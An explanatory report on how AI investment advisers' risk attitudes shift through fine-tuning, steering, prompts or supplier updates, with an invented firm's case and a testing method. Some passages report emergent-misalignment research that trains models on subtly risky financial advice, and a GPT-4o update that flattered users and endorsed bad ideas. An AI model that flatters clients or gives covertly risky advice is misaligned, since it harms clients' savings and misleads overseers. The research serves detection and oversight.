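# How Financial Suitability Rules Treat an AI Adviser Whose Attitude to Risk Changes

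## What a shift in an AI adviser's risk attitude is

An AI adviser is a system built on a language model that recommends investments to a person or makes them on the person's behalf. It has to decide how much of the client's money should go into stocks, which tend to earn more over long periods than bonds or cash but can lose a third of their value in a bad year. Its risk attitude is how much risk it accepts in its advice or choices. That attitude can shift when a firm trains the model further, edits it or takes an update from a supplier. A client who asks the same question in March and April may then get a riskier or safer portfolio the second time, even though nothing in her life has changed. Financial regulators have long required that advice suit the client, but they wrote their rules with human advisers and fixed questionnaires in mind, and it is unclear whether those rules cover such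 a shift.

### From a client's answers to a share of stocks

An adviser begins by asking about the client's risk tolerance and risk capacity, which people often confuse. Risk tolerance is how much risk the client is willing to take, and risk capacity is how much she can afford to lose given her finances and time horizon. A retired teacher who enjoys speculation but lives off her savings has a high tolerance and a low capacity, while a young surgeon who has a secure salary but cannot sleep when markets fall has the opposite.

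Davies (2017), in *New Vistas in Risk Profiling*, treats risk tolerance and risk capacity as upper limits. He argues that most people should take as much risk as both allow, so the lower limit decides. This is usually capacity, because most investors will have to fund much of their future spending from their investments. Yet advisers put most of their effort into measuring tolerance, which is easier. Davies uses "tolerance" to mean a stable, considered willingness to take risk over the long run, which excludes the fear or excitement a client shows in a particular month.

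A robo-adviser, the older kind of automated adviser, uses fixed rules to turn a client's questionnaire answers into a portfolio. The American brokerage Schwab has published the method behind one such questionnaire, which has five questions about capacity and five about willingness. Each answer is assigned a number, and these numbers produce two scores of up to 100 points that count equally in the choice of portfolio. For its retail service, Schwab's *Guide to risk profiles* lists the share of stocks for each profile. The shares range from 20% to 94%, with 42–50% for "Moderate" and 58–66% for "Moderate Growth".

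Equal weights can mask a client's low capacity for risk. A client who scores 30 on capacity and 90 on willingness averages 60, the same as a client who scores 60 on both, though on Davies's reasoning the 30 should govern. CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling* (2020), a guide from the professional body for investment analysts, warns advisers against averaging factual and attitudinal answers in this way. But this criticism is possible only because the rule is written down. Anyone can work out its result for a given client, and the same scores will produce the same result next year unless someone rewrites the rule.

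According to the CFA Institute guide, no recognised regulator specifies how a risk profile should translate into a portfolio. For example, no official table sets the portfolio percentages for a client with a moderate risk profile.

### An attitude that no document states

A language model takes in the client's circumstances as text and returns a percentage with some reasons. It does this using a very large set of numerical weights rather than a scoring sheet, and training has adjusted those weights mostly for other purposes. Anyone who wants to know how the model chooses a client's portfolio has to experiment on it from outside.

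In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave 1,000 invented client profiles to four OpenAI models, then fitted simpler statistical models to the recommendations to see which facts about a client predicted them. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. For the largest model, GPT-5.4, the weight was more evenly spread.

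*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) traced the curve for seven current models. The researchers took 100 American households, held every other fact fixed, and changed only the client's rating of her own willingness to take risk, from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the recommended share of stocks by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model. At a rating of 0, two of the models recommended no stocks to any of the households, whatever their age or wealth. No rulebook contains these curves, and a small change to the prompt can shift them. In another test, the researchers added one line telling the models that people often answer the risk question differently a couple of years later. The average recommended share of stocks for clients who had refused all financial risk was then 22% instead of 4%, though the line contained nothing about how much risk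 to recommend. This was a change to the prompt, not to training, but it clearly shows how a change made for one purpose can also affect how much risk clients are told to take.

A model needs some attitude to risk to follow an instruction such as "moderate", because it has to turn the word into a number. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the attitudes models show when nobody specifies one. They had twelve models choose among assets described only by expected return and by standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary around their average. For example, a model might choose between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. All twelve models were risk averse, but the degree differed between developers, so a firm that switches supplier may acquire a different attitude without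 having decided to. Moving an option to another place in the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could also change how strongly a model favoured one asset over another. Buchanan and Foster allowed only a one-symbol answer, with no reasoning first, so an adviser that writes out its reasons may behave differently.

How a model chooses for itself and how it advises someone else are separate measurements. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave a Schwab questionnaire 100 times to each of three older models, asking them to answer as individual investors. GPT-4o came out moderately aggressive, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 came out moderate. These results are suggestive, but none of the models was advising anyone. There is some evidence that such tendencies carry over from one task to another. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in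 *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models on flying a drone, sorting emergency patients and allocating a portfolio. Five of them kept nearly the same order from boldest to most cautious across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. A compliance officer should therefore test the advice itself, since a model's attitude to risk in other tasks may not carry over to it.

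### Risk aversion and optimism

Risk aversion is how much expected return someone will give up to avoid uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin toss pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails, an average of $50. Someone who would take a guaranteed $40 instead gives up $10 of expected return. Someone who would accept no less than $48 gives up only $2, so they are less risk averse.

Now suppose the person who would have settled for $40 comes to think, wrongly, that the coin lands heads six times in ten. She will want more than $40 to give up her toss, although she dislikes uncertainty as much as before. She has become optimistic, which here means believing that returns will be higher, or losses rarer, than the evidence supports.

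Stocks work like the coin. *Heterogeneity in Expectations, Risk Tolerance, and Household Stock Shares* (Ameriks, Kézdi and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard theory, in which the share of an investor's portfolio held in stocks should rise with the return she expects, fall with the risk she perceives, and rise with her tolerance for risk. Either more optimism or less risk aversion therefore raises the share. Among more than 4,000 customers of the fund company Vanguard, Ameriks and colleagues found all three effects in the predicted direction, but at only about 5% of the predicted size. At least for people, then, the theory predicts the direction of a portfolio change fairly well but its size poorly. The size of the change for a language model has to be measured.

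Sun and colleagues define risk attitude more narrowly, as the step from perceived risk to decision, so a model that misreads a danger does not count as risk-seeking. That definition is sensible in a laboratory, but a client's savings are affected both by how the adviser perceives risk and by how it responds to the risk it perceives. This is a reason to use "risk attitude" for the two together, and to keep "optimism" for the first and "risk aversion" for the second.

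A model's aversion to risk and its optimism can change separately. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) identified features inside a small open model, Gemma 2, that were associated with particular concepts and could be turned up or down without retraining. Turning up the feature for risk aversion moved the model gradually from a risky investment towards a safe one. When two projects carried the same risk but one was worth more, the model chose the better project at every setting, as it should if only its aversion to risk had changed. Adjusting another feature, for positive sentiment, raised or lowered the share of company news that the model classed as good. Reading news more favourably is not quite the same as forecasting higher returns, but the two are closely related. Chen and colleagues also compared the model's explanations of its answers with the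 features that had contributed to them, and found the explanations unreliable. An adviser's explanation of why it now recommends more stocks is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

It matters whether riskier advice comes from an optimistic forecast or from lower risk aversion, because the two faults call for different arguments. An examiner can show that a forecast is too high by comparing it with past returns. A fall in risk aversion does not contradict any fact, so the examiner has to argue that the advice was based on a preference that was not the client's.

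### Whose risk?

Davies complains that the industry uses tolerance, capacity, appetite and attitude for different concepts, sometimes within a single firm. Official texts also vary in their terms. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, refers to the client's "risk tolerance" and "ability to bear losses". The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, applies "risk capacity" and "risk appetite" to the financial institution itself in its principles for boards and managers (FSB, 2013). The draft quoted in Investment Executive's *FSB consults on principles for risk appetite framework* defines a firm's risk appetite as the amount and kinds of risk it is willing to take on in pursuit of its own objectives.

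| Term | What it describes | What determines it | Where a reviewer would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The client's willingness to take risk | The client | The client's answers on file |
| Risk capacity | The loss that the client can bear | Her finances and time horizon | The client's file |
| Risk attitude | The risk that the model's choices or advice accept | Training, prompts and later changes | Nowhere, until someone measures it |
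| Risk appetite | The risk that a bank accepts for itself | The bank's board and senior managers | The bank's risk appetite statement |

A bank that confuses the model's attitude to risk with its own risk appetite can miss harm to clients. If the adviser puts clients into more stocks and the market falls, the clients bear the loss. The bank's own lending and trading may still be within its written appetite, so a risk committee that watches only those figures will notice nothing until clients complain.

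### From 52% to 65%

Suppose an invented firm, Tarn Hill, has an AI adviser that recommends 52% in stocks to a client whose answers place her in the middle of the range for both risk tolerance and risk capacity. Some clients find the adviser curt, so the firm fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples, in this case ones with a warmer tone. The firm doesn't intend to change the advice, but the adviser now recommends 65% to the same client with the same answers.

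Developers can deliberately change a model's risk attitude by such training, though at Tarn Hill the change was accidental. Buchanan and Foster set one open model to chosen levels of risk aversion, and *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares several methods and ranks further training as the most stable and effective.

A 13-point increase in stocks is large enough to matter. On Schwab's scale, 52% lies just above the "Moderate" band and 65% is near the top of "Moderate Growth". On the curves Bakshi and colleagues measured, the client would have had to rate her willingness to take risk about two points higher out of ten to get the same increase. If stocks fell by 40% and everything else held its value, she would lose 26% of her savings instead of about 21%. Chance seems an unlikely explanation for the increase, although one pair of answers from one client can't rule it out.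 When Bakshi and colleagues gave a model an identical prompt twice, the two recommendations differed by 0.6 to 4.2 points on average, depending on the model.

No error appears in any log. The system returned a valid percentage on time and in the right format, with fluent reasons and the friendlier tone the firm had wanted. Neither figure is absurd. Ross and Lo start from the premise that reasonable advisers will disagree about the exact allocation for a given client, and 65% might even be the better advice. But nobody at Tarn Hill chose it, and nobody there has both figures to compare. The client may have seen both if she asked before and after the fine-tune, but a client who arrives afterwards sees only the 65%.

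Four kinds of rules are relevant to the case. Suitability rules require that advice fit the particular client's goals, finances and risk tolerance. Disclosure rules require a firm to give clients and regulators accurate information about its services. Change-control rules require a firm to test, approve and record changes to its systems. Model risk management is the set of procedures a bank uses to build, check, approve and monitor the models it relies on. The main current text for American banks is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other banking agencies.

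Which of these, if any, would reveal the move from 52% to 65%? Would it do so before the friendlier version reached a client, at a routine review months later, or only after a bad year in the markets led the client to recheck the advice she was given?

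## How training and editing change a model's attitude to risk

Whether anyone at Tarn Hill notices the move from 52% to 65% depends partly on what caused it. Some changes leave files on the firm's own servers. Others happen at the supplier, and the firm's only evidence of them may be different advice. Such changes have six main causes.

| Route | Who makes the change | What a reviewer could find afterwards |
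|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples that involve risk | The firm's engineers or a contractor | The examples, a log of the training run and new weights |
| Fine-tuning for something else, such as tone | The firm's engineers or a contractor | The same files, with a stated purpose that has nothing to do with risk |
| Preference training, which rewards the answers that people or another model rank higher | Usually the model's developer, sometimes the firm | The rankings, if the firm did the training; otherwise whatever the developer publishes |
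| Steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations | An engineer with access to the model's internals | A list of numbers and a multiplier in the code that runs the model |
| A new system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation | Anyone with permission to edit it, often a product team | The text, and older versions if the firm keeps them |
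| A supplier's update | The supplier | A new version name, or nothing |

Steering is easy to miss because a reviewer who compares the model's weights before and after will find them identical. An employee can also use several of these methods without permission, as one did with the trading models at the investment firm Two Sigma.

### Setting the attitude on purpose

Developers can set a model's risk attitude quite precisely. Buchanan and Foster scored each asset as V = μ − γR, where μ is the expected return in per cent, R is μ² plus the square of the standard deviation, and γ is risk aversion, so a larger γ penalises uncertain assets more. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, until the strength of its preference between two assets matched the difference in V for a γ they chose. Its γ was 0.009 before training. With a target of 0.0045 it ended at 0.0046, and with a target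 of 0.0001 it ended at 0.00009, measured on choices that were not in the training data.

Suppose one asset returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 25%. Their values of R are 125 and 689, so the second asset scores higher whenever γ is below 3/564, or about 0.0053. On these estimates, the original Llama is more likely to choose the first asset, and both retrained versions are more likely to choose the second.

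*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* did something similar with preference training. It generated choices between pairs of lotteries, labelled each pair with the answer that a chosen value of γ would favour, and trained six open models on the results. Its γ comes from a standard formula in economics for the value of a payoff x, u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes the logarithm of x when γ is 1, so its scale differs from Buchanan and Foster's. A fair toss between $50 and $150 is worth a guaranteed $87 to someone with a γ of 1, and $90 to someone with a γ of 0.71. Someone with a γ of −5 would want $134 to give up the toss, which pays $100 on average.

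The instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, when trained towards a risk-loving γ of −5, gave the target's answer on 92.3% of new lotteries after ordinary fine-tuning and on 98.3% after preference training. The effect carried over more weakly to a 13-question investor questionnaire, where the model's score rose from 25.6 to 28.9, moving it from "average" to "above average" risk tolerance. Training towards a γ of 1 lowered the score only to 24.9.

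The researchers also asked versions of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, how likely they were to do various risky things and how dangerous those things were. The versions differed most in their willingness to take financial risks, such as betting a day's income at the races, and less in their willingness to take health, ethical or social risks. The risk-loving version also rated the activities as less dangerous. Its perception of risk had changed along with its choices, even though it was trained only on lotteries with stated odds, where it had no risks to estimate. A firm that tries to make its adviser less risk-averse may therefore also make it more optimistic.

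Very little training can change a model's attitude to risk. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. They used an adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to them. The correction to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, which in the smallest version are a single column and a single row. For the layer they changed, that comes to about 18,000 numbers in a model of some nine billion, so a reviewer cannot infer the size of an adapter's effect from the size of its file.

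The researchers then asked the model about itself, for example whether it preferred risk or safety. Nobody had trained it to answer such questions, but every answer matched the behaviour it had learned. A much larger adapter spread over all the layers did no better. The experiment followed up an earlier finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuned models can describe habits never described in their training.

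The result from Bozoukov and colleagues gives some hope that a compliance officer could find out whether an adviser has become bolder by asking it. However, they had pushed their model hard in one direction, and they scored its description of itself rather than any advice it gave. An adviser that has moved by 13 points may not describe the change as clearly. Chen and colleagues also found unreliable explanations, which is another reason not to rely on the adviser's answer.

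### Learning from risky advice

A firm might also train an adviser on examples of advice, perhaps its own records from years when markets rose. If the examples are too bold, the model can learn to misbehave in other areas as well as to give bold advice. Researchers call broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow task "emergent misalignment", and financial advice is one of the tasks they use to produce it.

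*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes one such training set, with 6,000 pairs of examples. Each financial question appears once in plain form and once with an added line in which the client says they are willing to take significant risks. The answers to both versions are subtly risky, so the client gets risky advice even without asking for it. They suggest putting emergency savings into volatile assets, borrowing to speculate, or concentrating savings in a few high-risk opportunities. Each example looks like an ordinary client question followed by a fluent reply, so someone checking for tone or grammar could pass them all.

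Training a model to misbehave on financial questions can also make it misbehave on other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to misbehave on medical, finance or sports examples. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its own subject eight times. The finance model gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the medical model and 27.3% for the sports model. The researchers also used fixed pairs of good and bad answers to measure how far training had raised the probability of the bad answer relative to the good one. In the finance model, it had risen for all 50 of the main pairs and for nine of the ten held back as a check, although the answers in those pairs came from the medical model. Training can therefore raise the relative probability of bad answers across a wide range of questions while most of what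 the model writes still looks fine.

These training sets are bad by design, while a firm's records would mix good advice with poor. The tests also counted misaligned answers in general, not the share of stocks in a portfolio. But they suggest that a firm could check for a shift caused by risky examples by asking the model questions unrelated to investing, since odd answers may be a sign of one.

### Steering and prompting

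Steering changes a model while it runs. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) derived their steering direction from the model's own choices between gambles. They gave Gemma 2 9B two gambles, each with some chance of paying $0, $50 or $100, and had it pick one. They then kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with a new random one and asked again, 3,000 times in all. Gambles that the model preferred were kept more often, so the kept gambles showed its preferences.

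Next, Zhu and colleagues asked the model how appealing each gamble was and recorded its internal activations as it processed the question. They used regression to find the combination of activations that best predicted a gamble's place on the map, which became the steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations should make the model more willing to take risks, and subtracting it should make the model more cautious.

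Steering the model with a vector built from its own choices changed how it chose in four classic gambles, including an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000, and a 5% chance of $100 against a certain $5. A cruder vector, built from the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety", had little effect on these choices. The vector from the model's own choices also changed how risky it rated 150 real activities, from bungee jumping to forms of cheating, and what it wrote about them. When steered towards risk, the model called the theft of a cable television connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts.

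A preference between small gambles carried over to very different tasks, but the researchers chose which layer of the network to steer separately for each task. They used the layer where steering worked best for the gambles (layer 39) and for the ratings (layer 8), and the last layer for the writing. They therefore did not show that one fixed edit changes all three at once, and they did not test portfolio advice.

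Chen and colleagues came closer to it. Their steering test compared a risky investment, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, with a safe one, US Treasury bonds. Steering moved Gemma 2 gradually from one to the other, but when the researchers instead used the prompt to tell the model to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk averse, its probability of choosing Treasuries jumped. The probability also jumped for GPT-5.5, a much larger commercial model, even when the researchers changed the instruction by one percentage point at a time.

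Part of the explanation is that steering adds the same direction to the activations every time, multiplied by a number, so doubling the number doubles the amount added. An instruction passes through the whole network as words, and the model may not treat "20% more" as twice "10% more". The design of the test with the fund and Treasuries also contributed, because Chen and colleagues chose their steering strengths to move the probability in roughly equal steps and had no way to calibrate the prompts like that.

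Their test with company news avoids this problem because they steered the feature for positive sentiment by fixed amounts, without that calibration. The share of news that the model called good rose gradually from 58.4% at the most negative setting to 67.6% with no steering and 77.4% at the most positive. Prompts that asked for less optimism cut the share to 0.2% or lower at every strength.

Prompting also had unintended effects. An instruction to be more risk averse changed the activity of features for other financial topics, in one case by about half as much as it changed the feature for risk aversion. Steering had not changed the model's choice between two equally risky projects, but strong enough instructions led it to pick the one worth $7 million over the one worth $12 million. The model had apparently put less weight on the projects' value and more on hedging.

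*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* supports the same conclusion. Prompts written in a bold or cautious tone moved every model's questionnaire score, sometimes from "average" to "high", but adding up to 40 worked examples to the prompt did not bring a model's choices closer to a chosen target. A product manager who adds "be slightly more cautious" to a system prompt can expect the advice to change, but can't count on the change being small. This helps explain the effect of the single added line in Bakshi and colleagues' test, which was not meant to change the model's attitude to risk.

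### Training for something else

Tarn Hill wanted a warmer tone and never asked for bolder advice. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, ran the closest experiment to this case. They fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be harmless, helpful and honest, then checked whether its attitude to risk had changed. They used only about 60 questions for each of the three virtues and set aside a quarter of them for testing.

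Before the training, the model put an average of $6.98 out of $10 into a gamble that would either double the money or lose it. After training on all three virtues, it put in $1.82. The researchers also gave it past returns and their standard deviations, and had it divide money between an S&P 500 fund and ten-year Treasury notes for a month. Training cut the share it put in stocks from 53.7% to 34.9% when the returns came from outside recessions, and from 43.3% to 4.2% when they came from recessions. Both falls are larger than Tarn Hill's 13-point rise, and the training had no financial purpose.

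Ouyang and colleagues considered whether the examples had taught the model caution directly. The harmlessness examples did touch on risk, for instance in refusals to explain how to make a bomb. But training on only the helpfulness examples or only the honesty examples also reduced the amount the model would gamble, even though neither set touched on risk. The researchers suspect that all such material has a general preference for safe answers.

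A firm that checked only general ability would have missed the shift in the model's attitude to risk. The trained model scored 36% on a general test of ability, against 28% for the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. A system prompt may not reverse the shift either, because the trained model still invested the least when the researchers instructed each version to love risk.

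The training also affected the model's forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues had each version read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predict whether capital spending would rise or fall, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average forecast was 0.124 for the original and 0.001 for the version trained on all three virtues. The trained model may have become less optimistic, but it may only have given more noncommittal answers, because "no change" and "no information" both counted as zero.

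The experiment has limits. The researchers chose Mistral because it had gone through little such training, which left more room for change, and they report a smaller effect in ChatGPT. Mistral is also old and small by current standards. Ordinary training by developers seems to have milder effects. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8 on the investor questionnaire before its developer trained it to follow instructions and 25.6 afterwards, while Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 26.9 to 22.7. All four scores count as "average".

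Instruction training had a larger effect on how the models responded to prompts. Given a bold prompt, the untrained Llama scored 31.2 and the trained one 42.2. Training also made Llama's choices easier to predict, raising the accuracy of the best formula from 70% to 94%. The study found that models further trained with human feedback fitted such formulas less well, but the six models in that comparison included one specialised in mathematics and one built for long reasoning, and either specialism could account for the difference.

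It is unclear whether a warmer tone makes advice bolder or more cautious. Ouyang and colleagues' training made their model more cautious, but it taught the model to refuse requests as well as to be polite, so the caution may not have come from the tone. A warmer tone might instead make advice bolder. Chen and colleagues made Gemma read company news more favourably by strengthening a feature that responds to expressions of positive sentiment and appreciation, which are common in friendly replies to clients. If Tarn Hill's examples strengthened a similar feature, they could have made the adviser more optimistic about stocks as well as kinder. This is a guess that would need testing on Tarn Hill's own model.

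### When the supplier changes the model

All of these experiments took place in laboratories. The evidence for accidental shifts in advisers that already serve clients is less direct, and much of it concerns what happens when a supplier changes its model.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had started to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that each looked helpful. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery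 and released the update anyway.

OpenAI's account describes a change in the model's manner and does not cover investment advice, but it shows that preference training can change a trait that nobody meant to change, and that a large developer can miss this before release. A model that has learned to flatter may agree with a client who is excited about a rising stock but give a calm client the same advice as before, so a firm that tested the model only with calm clients would not notice the change.

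Differences between existing models suggest how far an update could change the advice. On Buchanan and Foster's scale, risk aversion ranged from 0.003 to 0.011 across twelve models, nearly a fourfold difference. Models from the same developer also differed. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 0.008 and its later Gemma 4 31B scored 0.004. Between an asset that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and one that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 25%, the older model leans towards the first and the newer one towards the second. The two models also differ in size, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of an update, but a firm that switched from one to the other would get the whole difference, whatever its cause.

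Whether the firm would know about the switch depends on how it requests the model. Buchanan and Foster used both of the usual methods in their tests. They requested GPT-4o by a name ending in a date, 2024-08-06, which points to one fixed version, and one of Google's models by a name ending in "latest", which points to whatever version the supplier currently offers. A firm that uses the second kind of name can receive a different model overnight, with no change in its own code, prompts or training records.

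None of this evidence comes from comparing a real adviser's portfolios before and after an accidental change. The firm that runs the adviser is best placed to make that comparison, but it needs either the old model or a record of the old model's answers, and the old model may not remain available. Ouyang and colleagues ran some of their thirty models through Replicate, a company that hosts models. By the end of July 2024, about seven months after they had collected the models, Replicate had stopped offering two of them. The researchers could point readers to close substitutes elsewhere, which are good enough for repeating an experiment but not for establishing what an adviser would have recommended to a particular client before the change.

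## Measuring a model's risk attitude before and after a change

Tarn Hill did its own fine-tuning and still has the old model, so it can give the same clients to both versions and compare the answers. For this it needs a test panel, a fixed set of client profiles that every version receives in exactly the same words. The procedure is short:

1. Write the panel and freeze it, along with the system prompt, the menu of funds and any tools the adviser uses.
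2. Run the old version on the whole panel twice. The gaps between the two runs show how much the advice varies by chance.
3. Run the new version on the panel.
4. Subtract each client's old share of stocks from her new one, and compare these differences with the gaps between the two old runs.

The comparison has to be made client by client because an average can hide a shift. When Bakshi and colleagues told the models that risk answers are unreliable, the 18-point rise for clients who had refused all risk came with a fall of 6 to 8 points for those who had given the two boldest answers. The average rose by just 3 to 9 points for six of the seven models, so a firm that looked only at the average would have missed most of the shift.

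Some changes in the test itself can look like a change in the model. If the adviser writes prose, someone has to turn "keep most of it in a broad index fund" into a percentage. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used another language model for this, with fixed rules for extracting the numbers. A firm that does the same should keep that second model unchanged between runs. Web search made three of four models in Ross and Lo's tests recommend more similar portfolios to different clients, and the news a model finds will differ from week to week, so both versions should run on the same day. The firm should also count refusals separately, because dropping them would leave only the clients whom the new version still advised. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused very often when asked to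 choose between risky options.

The choice of test clients also matters. Ross and Lo invented theirs by Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts the range of each characteristic into equal slices and draws from every slice. Age, income and savings were almost unrelated across their 1,000 profiles, which makes it easy to see which one the model responds to but also produces many unusual people. Bakshi and colleagues used real households, described in tidy lists of facts. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans to write their own requests for advice and kept 952 of them. Only 34% gave a dollar amount when describing their finances, and the average question about investing was 27 words long. The best panel for Tarn Hill is probably a sample of its own clients' requests, with names removed, plus some invented profiles for combinations of characteristics that few of its clients have.

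### When the client's answer changes

A panel holds the client's answers fixed, and the main experiment by Bakshi and colleagues shows why this matters. They used the Survey of Consumer Finances, a Federal Reserve survey of the same households in 2007 and 2009. Both times, respondents chose one of four answers, from "substantial" to none, to describe how much financial risk they would take. Among people who answered both times, 41% chose a different answer in 2009.

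The researchers drew 800 of these households and wrote two profiles for each that differed only in whether they gave the 2007 or the 2009 answer. They then asked seven models what percentage of the household's financial assets should be in stocks. For the first 200 households, they sent each prompt twice to measure chance variation. The figures are average changes in the recommended share of stocks, in percentage points.

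| Model | All 800 households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds for good reason. But the researchers found swings of similar size, 11 to 18 points, when they used ratings from 171 people in Basel and Berlin who had rated their willingness to take risks twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. Rewording the prompt changed a model's average swing by at most 2.5 points. The swings were about twice as large for households under 40 as for those aged 60 and over, partly because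 the models cap the share of stocks they recommend to older clients.

Bakshi and colleagues estimated how far advice should move when a client's answer changes, allowing for the answer's unreliability. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.47, and facts such as age and wealth explained 21% of the variation in answers. These figures give a weight of (0.47 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or 0.33, so a one-level change in the answer should move the estimate of the client's real attitude by a third of a level. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should by this standard. This conclusion is less certain than the measured swings, because it treats every changed answer as noise and assumes how each model would respond to a perfectly reliable one. If the answers were much more reliable than they appear, with a correlation of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would roughly meet the standard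 and the other six would exceed it by 30–50%.

Asking clients about a changed answer helped far more than warning the models that such answers are unreliable. In a scripted test with 200 households, each client's latest answer was one level away from her previous one. When the models advised immediately, this change moved the recommended share of stocks by 33.5 percentage points on average. When they first asked about the difference and the client said she had picked the wrong statement, the share moved by only 1.9 points. When she said the change was deliberate, it moved slightly more than it did without the question. The warning reduced the unwanted swing to 17.8 points, but it also halved the response to deliberate changes. Real clients may give vaguer replies than the scripted ones.

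These results mean that a single changed answer can move the advice by more than the 13 points Tarn Hill is worried about. If a client complains that April's portfolio is riskier than March's, the firm should first check whether she gave the same answers both times. A fine-tune that made the adviser less likely to ask clarifying questions would also change what clients end up with, but the panel would not show this because it contains only one-line requests and replies.

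### How many clients the panel needs

The number of clients depends on the smallest shift the firm wants to detect, written d, and on the standard deviation of the client-by-client differences, written s. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the usual approximation is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. If s is 10 points, the firm needs about 32 clients to detect a shift of 5 points and about 197 to detect a shift of 2. Fewer than ten would usually be enough for a 13-point shift.

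The value of 10 points for s is an assumption that Tarn Hill should replace with its own figure after the first comparison. Part of s comes from chance variation in the model's answers, and the rest arises because a change in the model affects some clients more than others. Running each profile many times and averaging the answers reduces only the chance variation. For the noisiest model in Bakshi and colleagues' test, the average gap of 4.2 points between repeats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5.3, if the gaps follow a bell curve. Removing all of this variation would lower s from 10 to 8.5, and detecting a 2-point shift would then take 142 clients instead of 197. Adding clients is usually a better use of money than adding repeats.

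A panel of 197 clients can detect a 2-point shift in the average over all clients. To detect the same shift among retired clients alone, the firm needs about 197 retired clients, if their differences vary as much as those of all clients. Cost is hardly an obstacle. Bakshi and colleagues paid about $98 for the 47,264 requests in their main audit and its checks, or about a fifth of a cent each. At that price, Tarn Hill could run a 200-client panel three times for little more than a dollar, although an adviser with long prompts would cost more.

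### Two explanations for the same 65%

Suppose the panel confirms that the new version recommends about 13 points more in stocks to clients in the middle of the range. The firm still does not know whether the model has become more optimistic or less averse to risk. A rule that the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969 shows why the allocations cannot settle this:

share of stocks = (expected return above cash) / (γ × variance)

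The variance is the square of the volatility, which is the standard deviation of yearly returns, and γ is risk aversion on the scale that *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* used for its lotteries. Suppose the old version had a γ of 3 and expected stocks to beat cash by 4% a year, with a volatility of 16%. The rule gives a stock share of 0.04/(3 × 0.0256), or 52%. With the other inputs unchanged, the share rises to 65% if the expected premium over cash rises to 5%, if γ falls to 2.4, or if the perceived volatility falls to 14.3%. A premium of 4.5% with a γ of 2.7 and the original volatility also gives 65%.

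More allocation questions of the same kind would not help, because the premium and γ affect the share only through their ratio, so the firm has to ask about each separately. For the premium, it can ask both versions of the model what yearly return they expect from stocks and from cash over the next ten years, and how widely they expect stock returns to vary. For γ, it can ask about a gamble with stated odds, which leaves the model nothing to forecast. For example, it can ask for the smallest guaranteed sum a client should accept instead of a fair coin toss that will leave her with either $50,000 or $150,000. The answer is about $67,100 for a γ of 3 and about $71,400 for a γ of 2.4.

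| Version | Expected premium | Guaranteed sum | Share of stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4% | $67,100 | 52% |
| New, if only more optimistic | 5% | $67,100 | 65% |
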